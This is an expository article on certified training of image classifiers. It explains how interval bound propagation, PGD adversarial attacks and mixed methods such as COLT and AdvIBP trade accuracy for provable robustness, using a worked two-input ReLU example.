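# Certified training that mixes adversarial attacks with interval bounds

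## What does it mean to train a network to be provably robust?

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a program can afterwards prove that small changes to an input will not alter the network's answer. The methods address adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Testing a network against known attacks cannot show whether a better attack would succeed. A proof, or certificate, rules out every successful attack on one input within one range of changes.

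Most of this research concerns image classifiers built from ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The most accurate certified-training methods for such networks combine an adversarial attack, which underestimates how badly the network can do under the permitted changes to its input, with interval arithmetic, which overestimates it. After training, a separate program called the verifier supplies the proofs, because the quantity that these methods minimise does not guarantee robustness by itself.

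### Robustness over a box

An input x is a list of numbers, such as pixel values, and the perturbation radius ε is the most that any one of them may change. The allowed inputs are all x' with |x'ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i. They form a box centred on x, called the ℓ∞ ball because the ℓ∞ norm of a change is the size of its largest entry. For images with values scaled to between 0 and 1, a radius of 2/255 lets every colour value of every pixel change by up to two brightness steps out of 255, all at once and in any combination.

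A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and answers with the class that scores highest. Write y for the true class. For each rival class i, the logit difference is

Δᵢ(x') = (score of class i at x') − (score of class y at x').

The network is robust at x if Δᵢ stays below 0 for every rival i over the whole box. A network that gives the same wrong answer everywhere in the box is therefore not robust. Papers differ on the sign of Δ. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the rival's score from the true class's and requires a positive minimum, whereas *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the true class's score from the rival's and requires a negative maximum. The two conditions are equivalent. Under the second convention, which is used here, a larger Δ always means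 a worse result.

A network with two inputs is enough to show everything that follows. Let the original input be (0, 0) and let ε be 1, so that x1 and x2 each range from −1 to 1. Two hidden neurons compute

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + 0.5·x2).

The rival class scores h1 and the true class scores h2 + 1, so Δ = h1 − h2 − 1. At the original input, both neurons output 0, so Δ is −1 and the network classifies the input correctly. Applying a ReLU to two numbers never widens the gap between them. Inside the box, the gap between x1 + x2 and x1 + 0.5·x2 is 0.5·x2, which is at most 0.5. So h1 − h2 is also at most 0.5, and Δ is at most −0.5. The input (0.5, 1) reaches this maximum, with h1 = 1.5 and h2 = 1. Since Δ is negative throughout the box, the network is robust, with a margin of 0.5.

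### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, averaged over the training data. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, which depends on the scores only through the logit differences:

loss = ln(1 + Σ e^Δᵢ), summed over the rival classes.

With one rival class, as in the example, this is ln(1 + e^Δ), which equals ln 2 (about 0.693) when the two classes tie. Any smaller value means a correct answer.

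To train for robustness, one replaces the loss at x with the highest loss that any input in the box reaches, the worst-case loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this formulation, which comes from robust optimization, the standard one for deep networks:

minimise over the weights: the average over the data of [ the maximum over x' in the box of loss(x', y) ].

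The outer minimisation trains the network, and the inner maximisation searches for the allowed change that produces the highest loss. The formulation is appealing because a small inner maximum at some input guarantees that no allowed change can produce a large loss there, whatever method an attacker uses.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum at the scale training requires. Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and maximising Δ becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. The example has four. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) calls a network with about 8,300 ReLUs "small".

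Clever algorithms can skip many of the patterns, though apparently not in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Their proof had gaps. Showing that the problem is in NP requires a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed using an input that violates the property, but didn't show that it can be written down in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, used the on/off pattern as the evidence instead, and also repaired the proof that the problem is NP-hard. They showed that it remains NP-hard even for networks with a single layer and a single output, so making the network shallower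 doesn't remove the difficulty.

De Palma and colleagues point out that computing the worst-case loss exactly is as hard as verification. Training would require repeating this computation for every image at every step, so every practical method uses an estimate instead.

### An estimate from below: projected gradient descent

The cheapest way to estimate a maximum is to go looking for it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point in the box, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and moves every coordinate by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. If the move leaves the box, PGD puts the point back at the nearest place inside it, and then repeats:

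new x' = project onto the box ( x' + step size · sign(gradient of the loss at x') ).

In the example, suppose the attack starts at (0.5, 0.2) with a step size of 0.5. Both neurons are on, so Δ is 0.5·x2 − 1, which depends only on x2. The first step leads to (0.5, 0.7) and raises Δ from −0.9 to −0.65. The second overshoots to (0.5, 1.2), and the projection returns it to (0.5, 1), where Δ reaches its true maximum of −0.5. If the attack started at (−0.8, −0.5) instead, both neurons would be off and the gradient would be zero, so it would stay there, where Δ is −1.

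PGD returns a point in the box, so the loss at that point is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. How close the bound comes depends on chance and on how much computation the search uses. Mądry and colleagues gave evidence that it usually comes close. They restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conceded that isolated, much higher maxima might exist that a gradient search would miss.

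An attack can miss errors that exist. Gowal and colleagues give an example in which 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts found no error within radius 0.1 of a handwritten digit. The network still classified the worst image PGD found as an "eight", but exhaustive search then found an image in the same box that the network classified as a "two". Training on the points PGD finds, known as adversarial training, does produce networks that are hard to fool in practice, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no error exists.

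### An estimate from above: interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes the whole box of inputs through the network at once, rather than testing individual inputs, and keeps a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. A centre c and a radius r, each with one entry per neuron, describe the box at a given layer. Two rules are enough to propagate the box through a ReLU network.

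- For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, the new centre is Wc + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed.
- For a ReLU, apply the ReLU to the lower limit and to the upper limit separately.

The absolute value appears because an input that can move by r in either direction can move the output by up to |w|·r, whatever the sign of the weight w, and the worst case is the sum of these movements. According to Gowal and colleagues, the whole computation takes about as long as running the network twice, which is fast enough to repeat at every training step. Later work has kept the same rules. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) restates them and describes IBP as the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods.

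In the example, the input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). The first linear layer keeps the centre at (0, 0) and enlarges the radius to (2, 1.5), so the inputs to the two ReLUs lie in [−2, 2] and [−1.5, 1.5]. Both ReLUs are unstable, meaning that their input ranges include 0 and they may be on or off. After the ReLUs, h1 lies in [0, 2] and h2 in [0, 1.5], so their centres are 1 and 0.75, with radii of the same size. The last layer computes Δ = h1 − h2 − 1, which has a centre of 1 − 0.75 − 1 = −0.75 and a radius of 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. IBP therefore bounds Δ between −2.5 and 1.

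That is true but unhelpful, because the upper limit is positive and IBP therefore cannot exclude an error, although the real maximum is −0.5. The limits for h1 and h2 are each exact, but a value of +1 would require h1 = 2 and h2 = 0 at the same input. The neuron h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1), where h2 is 1.5. A box cannot represent the fact that two neurons rise and fall together, so IBP must allow for combinations that no input produces. Müller and colleagues illustrate a very similar case with a one-layer network whose true maximum is −0.3 and whose interval bound is 0.6. In deeper networks, each layer starts from the previous layer's inflated box, and the errors compound.

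Gowal and colleagues merge the subtraction of the logits into the last linear layer and bound Δ directly, instead of bounding each logit and subtracting the bounds. This refinement, now common, cancels part of the effect of any hidden neuron that feeds both logits. In the example, no neuron feeds both, so both methods give +1.

Substituting the upper bound on each Δᵢ into the cross-entropy formula gives a training loss. Because cross-entropy increases with every Δᵢ, this loss is never lower than the worst-case loss. The estimates for the two-input network are as follows.

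| Source of the value | Δ | ln(1 + e^Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Original input (0, 0) | −1 | 0.313 |
| Attack point (0.5, 1), which is also the true worst case | −0.5 | 0.474 |
| IBP upper bound | +1 | 1.313 |

The attack loss never exceeds the worst-case loss, which never exceeds the IBP loss. Here the attack happens to find the exact worst case, so all the error comes from the IBP bound. Training on the IBP loss of 1.313 would strongly push the network to fix a weakness it doesn't have.

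### Three accuracies

Researchers report results as shares of a test set. Standard accuracy, also called natural or clean accuracy, is the share of unmodified inputs that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly under every attack tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the network correctly classifies every point in the box around the input.

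The true share of inputs on which the network is robust lies between its certified and adversarial accuracy. Adversarial accuracy can overstate this share because a stronger attack might succeed where the others failed, and certified accuracy can understate it because a verifier may fail to find a proof that exists. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) defines certified accuracy through complete verification, which settles every case given enough time. In practice, that time is limited. Gowal and colleagues stopped their solver after ten minutes per image, fell back on a faster approximate check, and counted an image as vulnerable if that failed too. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as the network. The two-input network would have a certified accuracy of zero with IBP as its verifier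 and 100% with any verifier that tracks how h1 and h2 move together.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) shows how much standard, adversarial and certified accuracy can differ. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a radius of 2/255, a network trained on PGD attacks reached a standard accuracy of 88.67% and an adversarial accuracy of 72.41%. Given 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier proved none of the first ten robust, so the network's certified accuracy was approximately zero. The same architecture trained with IBP reached 67.49% standard, 56.10% adversarial and 55.99% certified accuracy, which means the verifier found a proof for nearly every image that the attacks could not break.

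So the PGD network may well be robust on more images than the IBP network, but nobody can say which ones. The IBP network comes with proofs, but its standard accuracy is 21 points lower, a drop that researchers largely attribute to over-regularization, the penalty that training imposes on a network for errors in the bound. In the same comparison, a network trained with MTL-IBP, one of the losses that mix attacks with interval bounds, reached 78.82% standard, 67.69% adversarial and 64.41% certified accuracy. Its true robust accuracy lies between the last two figures, and even the lower one is well above what IBP training achieved.

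### A sound loss and a sound certificate

The word "sound" has two easily confused uses in this field. A training loss is sound if it is never below the worst-case loss. The IBP loss is sound, but an attack loss is not, and a mixture of the two generally isn't either. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) sorts training methods on this basis and calls its own method unsound. A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, which is the definition in *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025).

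In IBP training, the same calculation can both train the network and certify its robustness. If the IBP loss at some input is below ln 2, every upper bound on Δ must be negative, so the loss value itself proves robustness at that input. An unsound loss does not provide such a proof, so a reader might wrongly conclude that a network trained with one can have at best an approximate guarantee.

A network trained with an unsound loss estimate can still be certified, because the verifier takes only the finished weights, an input and a radius. Suppose training had used the PGD run that stalled at (−0.8, −0.5) and reported a loss of 0.313, well below the true worst case of 0.474. That estimate is unsound, but the proof that Δ = h1 − h2 − 1 never exceeds −0.5 anywhere in the box still holds, since it doesn't use the loss. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) accordingly counts as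 certified training both the methods that build a sound procedure into the loss and those that use heuristics to make a later sound procedure easier.

A certificate has the same limits however the network was trained. It does not cover rotations or other changes that move the input outside the box. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that in deployment, where nobody supplies the true label, a certificate shows only that the prediction is constant across the box, not that it is correct or that the input is untampered. Szász and colleagues add that current verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed program rounds its numbers and may behave differently.

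The choice of loss affects how many certificates the verifier can issue and how much work each one takes. De Palma notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) that networks trained on sound bounds are easy to verify with the same quickly computed bounds, whereas networks trained with mixed losses depend on branch and bound, a search that splits a hard case into easier ones. Pure PGD training is the extreme case. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the verifier could not issue any certificates for the PGD network within its time limit.

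## Why do losses built on guaranteed bounds cost so much accuracy?

In the CTBENCH comparison on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, IBP training left CNN7, a seven-layer network, 21 points less accurate on unmodified images than PGD training did. PGD training itself lowered accuracy by less than three points from the 91.27% that Mao and colleagues measured for the same network with ordinary training, which makes no attempt at robustness. The additional 21-point loss under IBP comes from making robustness provable, and it doesn't make the network any harder to attack.

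### A margin and a radius

For each rival class i, IBP produces an interval for Δᵢ with a centre cᵢ and a radius rᵢ. The training loss uses the upper end of each interval:

IBP loss = ln(1 + Σ e^(cᵢ + rᵢ)), summed over the rival classes.

Müller and colleagues interpret the centre as an accuracy term and the radius as a robustness term. The centre is roughly the logit difference at the original image, so a more negative centre means a more confident correct answer. The two can differ because unstable ReLUs shift the centre. In the two-input network, the centre is −0.75 and the logit difference is −1. The radius limits how far a perturbation can move the logit difference. When the largest cᵢ + rᵢ is positive, the loss lies between that sum and the sum plus ln n, where n is the number of classes. With ten classes, ln n is about 2.3, so for images with large bounds the loss is close to centre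 plus radius.

The two-input network's output interval has a radius of 1.75. If the radius were zero, the IBP loss would be 0.387 instead of 1.313, so most of the loss comes from the radius. Most of the radius is error, because the true worst case of −0.5 is only 0.25 above the centre.

Since the loss depends on c and r only through their sum, cutting the radius by 0.1 lowers it exactly as much as improving the margin by 0.1. An easy way to cut the radius is to make the network respond less to its input, which is where accuracy suffers. Suppose training can scale the contribution of the hidden neurons by a factor s:

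Δ = s·(h1 − h2) − 1.

The IBP upper bound at the input (0, 0) is now 2s − 1, so IBP proves robustness there only if s is below 0.5. We can add a second training input, (0, 4), from the rival class. Its h1 is 4 and its h2 is 2, so Δ is also 2s − 1, but here Δ must be positive, which requires s above 0.5. No value of s meets both conditions, and replacing the constant 1 with another number doesn't help. Yet the original network, with s = 1, classifies both inputs correctly and is robust at both, with Δ never falling below 0.5 around (0, 4). The conflict between certifying the first input and classifying the second correctly is a small example of over-regularization, and it comes entirely from the error in the bound.

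Some of the conflict between accuracy and robustness is real. Müller and colleagues point out that a robust network has to disregard fine image detail that may help it classify. They also measured how well the two aims agree in a network trained with IBP on CIFAR-10. The gradients of the IBP loss and the ordinary loss had an average cosine similarity of 0.56, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

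### How the radius grows with depth

A linear layer turns a radius r into |W|r. If every input to the layer has the same radius, each neuron multiplies it by the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights, the ℓ1 norm of its row in W. In the two-input network, these sums are 2 and 1.5. Neurons in image classifiers have far more incoming weights, and Müller and colleagues measured growth factors between 10 and 100 for most linear and convolutional layers.

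ReLU layers shrink the box, but not by enough. A neuron that is off throughout the box has an output radius of zero, one that is on throughout keeps its radius, and very wide input ranges are cut roughly in half. CNN7 has seven linear or convolutional layers with six ReLU layers between them. Even if each linear layer multiplied the radius by only 10 and each ReLU layer halved it, the total factor would be 10⁷/2⁶, or about 156,000. An input radius of 2/255 would become an output radius of about 1,200, which is useless as a bound on a logit difference. Each further layer multiplies the result again, so the growth is exponential in depth. (The radius also grows faster than in proportion to the size of the input box, which becomes important for SABR.)

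IBP training has to reverse this growth, and the ReLUs in trained networks show how it does so. Müller and colleagues used interval bounds to classify the ReLUs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255. In the IBP network, 73.2% were off throughout the box, 25.6% were on throughout, and only 1.18% were unstable. In a PGD network, 65.5% were classified as unstable, but many of these must never actually switch, because the bounds used to classify them were loose.

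An inactive neuron adds nothing to the radius, but it also carries no information about the image. The CTBENCH measurements suggest that inactive neurons can't fully explain the lost accuracy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at a radius of 0.1, MTL-IBP and TAPS (which uses interval bounds for the first layers and an attack for the rest) leave fewer neurons active than IBP does, yet both are more accurate. The restrictions that IBP places on the weights probably matter more.

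### Propagation tightness

A growing radius isn't an error in itself, because the true range of the outputs may grow too. What matters is how far the interval bound exceeds that range. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure this with a ratio that they call propagation tightness:

tightness = radius of the smallest box that contains every true output / radius of the IBP box.

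A tightness of 1 means that the interval bounds are exact, and a value near 0 means that they are almost worthless.

In a network of two linear layers without ReLUs, the true output radius is |W₂W₁|ε and the IBP radius is |W₂||W₁|ε. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so positive and negative effects can't cancel. The two-input network behaves like this wherever both of its ReLUs are on. There Δ is 0.5·x2 − 1, because x1 raises h1 and h2 equally and its effects cancel. For a small box of radius ε, the true output radius is 0.5ε, but IBP adds 2ε and 1.5ε to get 3.5ε. The tightness is 1/7, or about 0.14.

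IBP is exact in a two-layer linear network only if all the routes from an input to an output push in the same direction, which restricts what the network can compute. Suppose that brightening pixel A raises the scores of both "cat" and "dog", and that brightening pixel B raises the score of "cat". If the bounds are exact and all the weights involved are nonzero, brightening pixel B cannot lower the score of "dog". A network with d inputs and d outputs has d² such effects, and Mao and colleagues show that the designer can choose the signs of only 2d − 1 of them, or 19 out of 100 when d = 10.

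Networks start training far from this condition. With random initial weights, tightness falls as one over the square root of the width, to about 0.056 for a hidden layer of 500 neurons, and it falls exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues prove, for linear networks and under fairly strong assumptions, that a small gradient step to reduce the part of the IBP loss caused by the box does not reduce tightness. For ReLU networks, they measure a local version of tightness that holds fixed which neurons are active at the image. On a small MNIST network, this local value was within about 0.5% of the exact one at radii up to 0.05.

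Measurements support the theory. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a four-layer network had a tightness of 0.803 after IBP training and 0.001 after PGD training. The high tightness after IBP training explains why the certified and adversarial accuracies of IBP networks are nearly equal. Their interval bounds are already almost exact, so a better verifier can certify few additional inputs.

The loss of accuracy appears even on the training data. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP and recorded the share of training images that IBP could certify. The share peaked at seven layers and then fell, although a deeper network should fit its training data at least as well as a shallower one. Widening the networks helped more, and the share kept rising up to 16 times the normal width, though by less and less. On test images, however, doubling the width of CNN7 raised the standard accuracy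 of IBP training only from 67.93% to 68.06%.

Networks with tight interval bounds can, in principle, be accurate. Mao and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Baader and colleagues showing that ReLU networks that IBP can analyse to any desired precision can approximate any continuous function. In the two-input problem, setting Δ = ReLU(0.5·x2) − 1 lets IBP prove robustness at (0, 0), and the network also classifies (0, 4) correctly. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a network will be of a practical size or that gradient descent will find it.

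### Why tighter bounds did not solve the problem

If the error in the bound does the damage, the obvious remedy is a better bound. Linear relaxations enclose each unstable ReLU between two sloping lines instead of two constants. The bound on a neuron then remains a formula in the network's inputs, and opposite effects can cancel. For a ReLU with input range [l, u], a relaxation called DeepZ uses two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). In the two-input network at (0, 0) both slopes are 0.5, which gives

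h1 ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1 and h2 ≥ 0.5·(x1 + 0.5·x2).

So Δ is at most 0.25·x2, or 0.25, compared with IBP's upper bound of 1. This tighter bound still doesn't prove robustness, but it removes half of the error.

Training on such bounds produced worse networks. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional network on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 with each of five relaxations, and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. CROWN has the same upper line as DeepZ but chooses its lower line case by case. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output, and hBox uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs. The tightness score here summarises how many images each relaxation certifies, across a range of radii, on one ordinarily trained network, which is a different measure from propagation tightness.

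| Relaxation | Tightness score | Continuous loss | Highly sensitive to weights | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | no | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | no | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | yes | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | yes | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | yes | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues prove that, on any fixed network, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies. The best possible weights for hBox are therefore at least as good as the best for IBP, so hBox's lower score means that training failed to find them. The researchers attribute such failures to two properties of the loss.

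One problem is that the bound can jump when the network's parameters change slightly. CROWN sets the lower line of an unstable ReLU to the constant 0 if the input range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and otherwise to a line of slope 1. In the two-input network, the range of h2 is [−1.5, 1.5], exactly at the switching point. CROWN therefore uses the constant, and its bound on Δ is 1, no better than IBP's. A tiny positive bias on h2 would lower the bound to just under 0.5 and the loss from 1.313 to about 0.974. But when the bias is zero or slightly negative, the bound doesn't depend on it, so the gradient doesn't reflect the improvement that a slightly positive bias would bring. Elsewhere the jump may make the loss worse, and a training step can land in a poor region from which gradient descent doesn't recover.

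The other property is sensitivity. If the first-layer weights move a small distance along a line, IBP bounds change piecewise linearly. DeepZ and CROWN bounds change as ratios of polynomials, because their slopes depend on the weights. For three linear layers of 100 neurons each, the worst-case degree of these polynomials is 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck. Jovanović and colleagues tried to improve the relaxations one property at a time, but improving one property tended to worsen another, and none of the modified versions beat IBP.

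Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, reached a similar diagnosis by tracking how much the loss varied along each gradient step. Certified training normally starts with a tiny radius and increases it gradually. The tighter methods had lower loss at first, but their rougher loss surfaces hindered training as the radius grew. This implies that tighter bounds should still give better results when the final radius is small, and they did, so the "paradox" that looser bounds train better does not hold at every radius. On CIFAR-10 with a shallow network, a method equivalent to DeepZ certified 51.5% of images at radius 2/255, against 44.6% for IBP. At 8/255 it certified 27.0%, against 29.1% for IBP.

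*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence for the diagnosis. The method averages the loss, or its gradient, over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps and shallow local minima. With a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, smoothing raised the certified accuracy of DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN, from 53.16% to 54.91%. On the same network, MTL-IBP reached 53.81% and IBP 45.36%. But tight bounds with smoothing don't always beat IBP. With a three-layer network at 8/255, the best smoothed result was 22.19%, against 25.72% for ordinary IBP training.

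Compute is the more immediate obstacle. Smoothing the gradient only doubles the compute needed for training, but DeepPoly bounds alone require too much for CNN7. The largest CIFAR-10 network that Balauca and colleagues trained this way reached 59.34% certified accuracy, about five points below MTL-IBP on CNN7.

### The case for an unsound loss

Interval bounds take little compute and are easy to optimise, but they are too loose. Tighter guaranteed bounds are either hard to optimise or take too much compute. Training can keep interval arithmetic and tighten the bounds only by giving up the guarantee that the training loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

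Training without a sound loss gives up less than it might seem to, because a sound loss gives a guarantee only for the images and weights on which it is computed. Every new image needs its own proof, whichever loss trained the network. Soundness also means that the estimate can never fall below the worst-case loss, so its errors can't average out. In *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, Mao and colleagues argue that the IBP loss systematically underestimates how robust the network is, and that a more precise estimate leaves the network more capacity for accurate predictions. High propagation tightness doesn't seem to be necessary for certification. In CTBENCH, the networks with the best certified accuracy at small radii had a tightness close to 0.

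Training with an attack-based loss may leave real weaknesses uncorrected if the attack misses part of the box where the network makes an error. An IBP loss would account for such an error because the interval bounds cover the whole box.

A weakness that the loss misses during training cannot lead to a false certificate, because the verifier still checks the whole box afterward. The network gets no certificate at that image, which lowers its certified accuracy, the measure researchers use to compare these methods. An unsound loss that misses too much will therefore do badly on this measure. MTL-IBP does well on it. In CTBENCH, the verifier certified the MTL-IBP network on more CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 than the IBP network classified correctly under attack.

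This reply holds for images with certificates, but when an image has none, a user can't tell whether the network is vulnerable there or the verifier ran out of time. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that unsound losses can make networks harder to certify, and say that such losses became practical only with recent progress in verifiers.

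## How did the first methods combine attacks with bounds?

Even early IBP training did not use interval bounds alone. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues combined the IBP loss with the clean loss, which is the ordinary cross-entropy at the unmodified image:

training loss = κ · clean loss + (1 − κ) · IBP loss.

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls gradually to 1/2, while the radius grows from 0 to its target. At radius 0 the box is a single point and the two losses are equal. Training therefore begins as ordinary classification and gradually requires more robustness.

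The radius had to grow slowly. On CIFAR-10 it took 150 passes through the training data to reach its target. According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), raising the radius 2.5 times faster on MNIST kept IBP training from converging. Even at the original pace, a CIFAR-10 network trained for a radius of 4/255 went more than 100 passes without any certified test images, although its standard accuracy rose quickly.

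Like an attack loss, the clean loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but it involves no search for a worse point, so all the pressure towards robustness comes from the IBP term. Fan and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, object that a low clean loss does not guide a network towards robustness, and they put an attack loss in its place. (The clean-to-IBP mixture isn't strictly sound either. Once training has made the interval bounds nearly exact, averaging them with the clean loss gives a value below the worst case.)

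### COLT: an attack inside a bounded region

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) introduced convex layer-wise adversarial training (COLT), which bounds the early layers of a network and attacks the later ones. The first stage is adversarial training on the input box. The second stage freezes the weights of the first layer, computes a region meant to contain everything that layer can output, and runs PGD inside that region to look for hidden values that make the remaining layers fail. Each later stage freezes one more layer and moves the attack one layer deeper, for a total of four stages in a five-layer network.

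The region is a zonotope, the shape that DeepZ's parallel lines produce. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020), which reuses COLT's procedure, writes it as a centre plus a linear function of numbers that each range from −1 to 1. For the two-input network, the hidden layer's zonotope is

h1 = 0.5 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5·e1

h2 = 0.375 + 0.5·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 0.375·e2.

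e1 and e2 stand for the error that the two unstable ReLUs introduce. Because x1 and x2 appear in both lines, the zonotope partly captures that h1 and h2 rise together. An attack on the output layer searches over all four variables and finds the highest loss when x1, x2 and e1 are 1 and e2 is −1. This gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0.75, a pair of values that no real input produces, and Δ = 0.25. The loss there is 0.826, between the true worst case of 0.474 and the IBP loss of 1.313.

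In this small example, only a linear layer remains after the zonotope, so the attack can find the exact maximum over the region. COLT always leaves at least one ReLU layer to attack, and PGD may then miss the worst point. The zonotope's error raises the estimate and the attack's error lowers it, so the result can be above or below the true worst-case loss.

Training cannot send gradients from the attack back into the bounded layers because, as Mao and colleagues note, the derivative of the attack point with respect to the bounds is not well defined. Changing a first-layer weight changes the zonotope and may move the attack point. But PGD finds that point by repeated steps and clipping, and a point in the interior may not move when the region's edge does. COLT avoids the problem by freezing the bounded layers, so the first layer can no longer learn to exclude impossible points such as (2,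 0.75), though the later layers can learn to tolerate them. TAPS later introduced an artificial gradient to address the problem.

COLT shapes a layer's bounds with a penalty in the stage before it freezes that layer. For every unstable ReLU in the layer with input range [l, u], it adds a multiple of (−l)·u, the area between DeepZ's two lines. In the two-input network, this area is 4 for h1 and 2.25 for h2, and it falls to 0 once a neuron is always on or always off. Fan and Li found this approach unsatisfying because someone must choose the strength of each penalty by hand and none of the penalties guarantees a tighter region. They also observed that when the region is loose, strong attack points are easy to find far from its edge, so reducing the loss at those points may not shrink the region.

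COLT was slow to train. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, timed the original code on a single GPU at about 48 hours for the five-layer network used at radius 2/255, and 12.5 hours for the four-layer network used at 8/255. Each stage is a separate training run with its own radius, penalty strength and learning rate. The zonotope also takes a lot of computation, because every neuron needs a coefficient for each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 input values, and more for the unstable ReLUs. COLT estimates the sums of these coefficients from random projections, so the bounds it uses in training are approximate.

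But much of the 48 hours was due to the software. When De Palma and colleagues rewrote COLT in another framework and estimated the sums differently, the same training took 8.5 hours, and training the smaller network took under three.

Certification took longer still. SRI Lab, ETH Zurich (2020), which published COLT's code, warns that certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images can take several days and requires Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs. These are linear programs in which some variables may take only whole values. For an unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u] and output h, the program has a variable a that is either 0 or 1 and four constraints:

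h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Setting a to 0 forces h to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces h to equal z, so the program describes the neuron exactly. A COLT network needs this precision because COLT's training loss never required that a quick bound prove robustness. For the two-input network, a program with two such variables proves robustness by finding the true maximum, which the zonotope bound cannot do. The solver may have to try both values of each variable, so the penalty on unstable ReLUs also saves solving time.

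### AdvIBP: two losses and a special optimizer

Fan and Li's method, AdvIBP, keeps the whole network trainable by computing the attack and the interval bound separately, from the same input box. A one-step attack from a random starting point gives a lower estimate of the worst-case loss, and IBP gives an upper one. AdvIBP treats the two losses as separate tasks because a weight change that reduces one may increase the other.

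At each step, AdvIBP compares the gradients of the two losses. If they point in broadly similar directions, it updates the weights along the line that bisects the angle between them, which should reduce both losses. If they conflict, AdvIBP gives one loss priority and removes from its gradient the part that would increase the other. For example, if the attack gradient is (1, 0) and the IBP gradient is (−0.6, 0.8), they conflict because their dot product is −0.6. Adding 0.6 times the IBP gradient to the attack gradient gives (0.64, 0.48), which is perpendicular to the IBP gradient. A small step against this new gradient lowers the attack loss and leaves the IBP loss roughly unchanged.

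Which loss gets priority depends on how strong the attack appears to be. With g as the gradient of the loss at the attack point x', AdvIBP computes

c = ε · (sum of the absolute values of g) − (x' − x) · g.

This is how much more the attacker could increase the loss within the box if the loss were linear. When c is small, the method treats the attack as strong and gives the attack loss priority. The threshold for a small c falls to zero during training, so late conflicts are mostly resolved in favour of IBP. But c can be small both when an attack succeeds and when it gets stuck. In the two-input network, c is 0 at the true worst case, (0.5, 1), and also at (−0.8, −0.5), where the gradient is zero and the attack stalls.

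AdvIBP weights the two losses using running averages of past gradients. Calculating the weights from the current batch would bias the update, because the same random sample would determine both the gradients and their weights. In Fan and Li's comparison, IBP failed to certify 9.1% to 31.9% fewer images after training with AdvIBP than after training with a plain sum of the two losses. This is evidence against an equal sum, but not against every fixed weighting, and MTL-IBP later returned to a simple weighted average.

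AdvIBP still required a lot of computation. One pass over the data takes about as long as in ordinary training, but the full method also uses COLT's layer-by-layer stages, with 3,200 passes for each layer on CIFAR-10. A network with 1.2 million parameters took 81 hours to train on one GPU, and one with 17 million took 147 hours on four.

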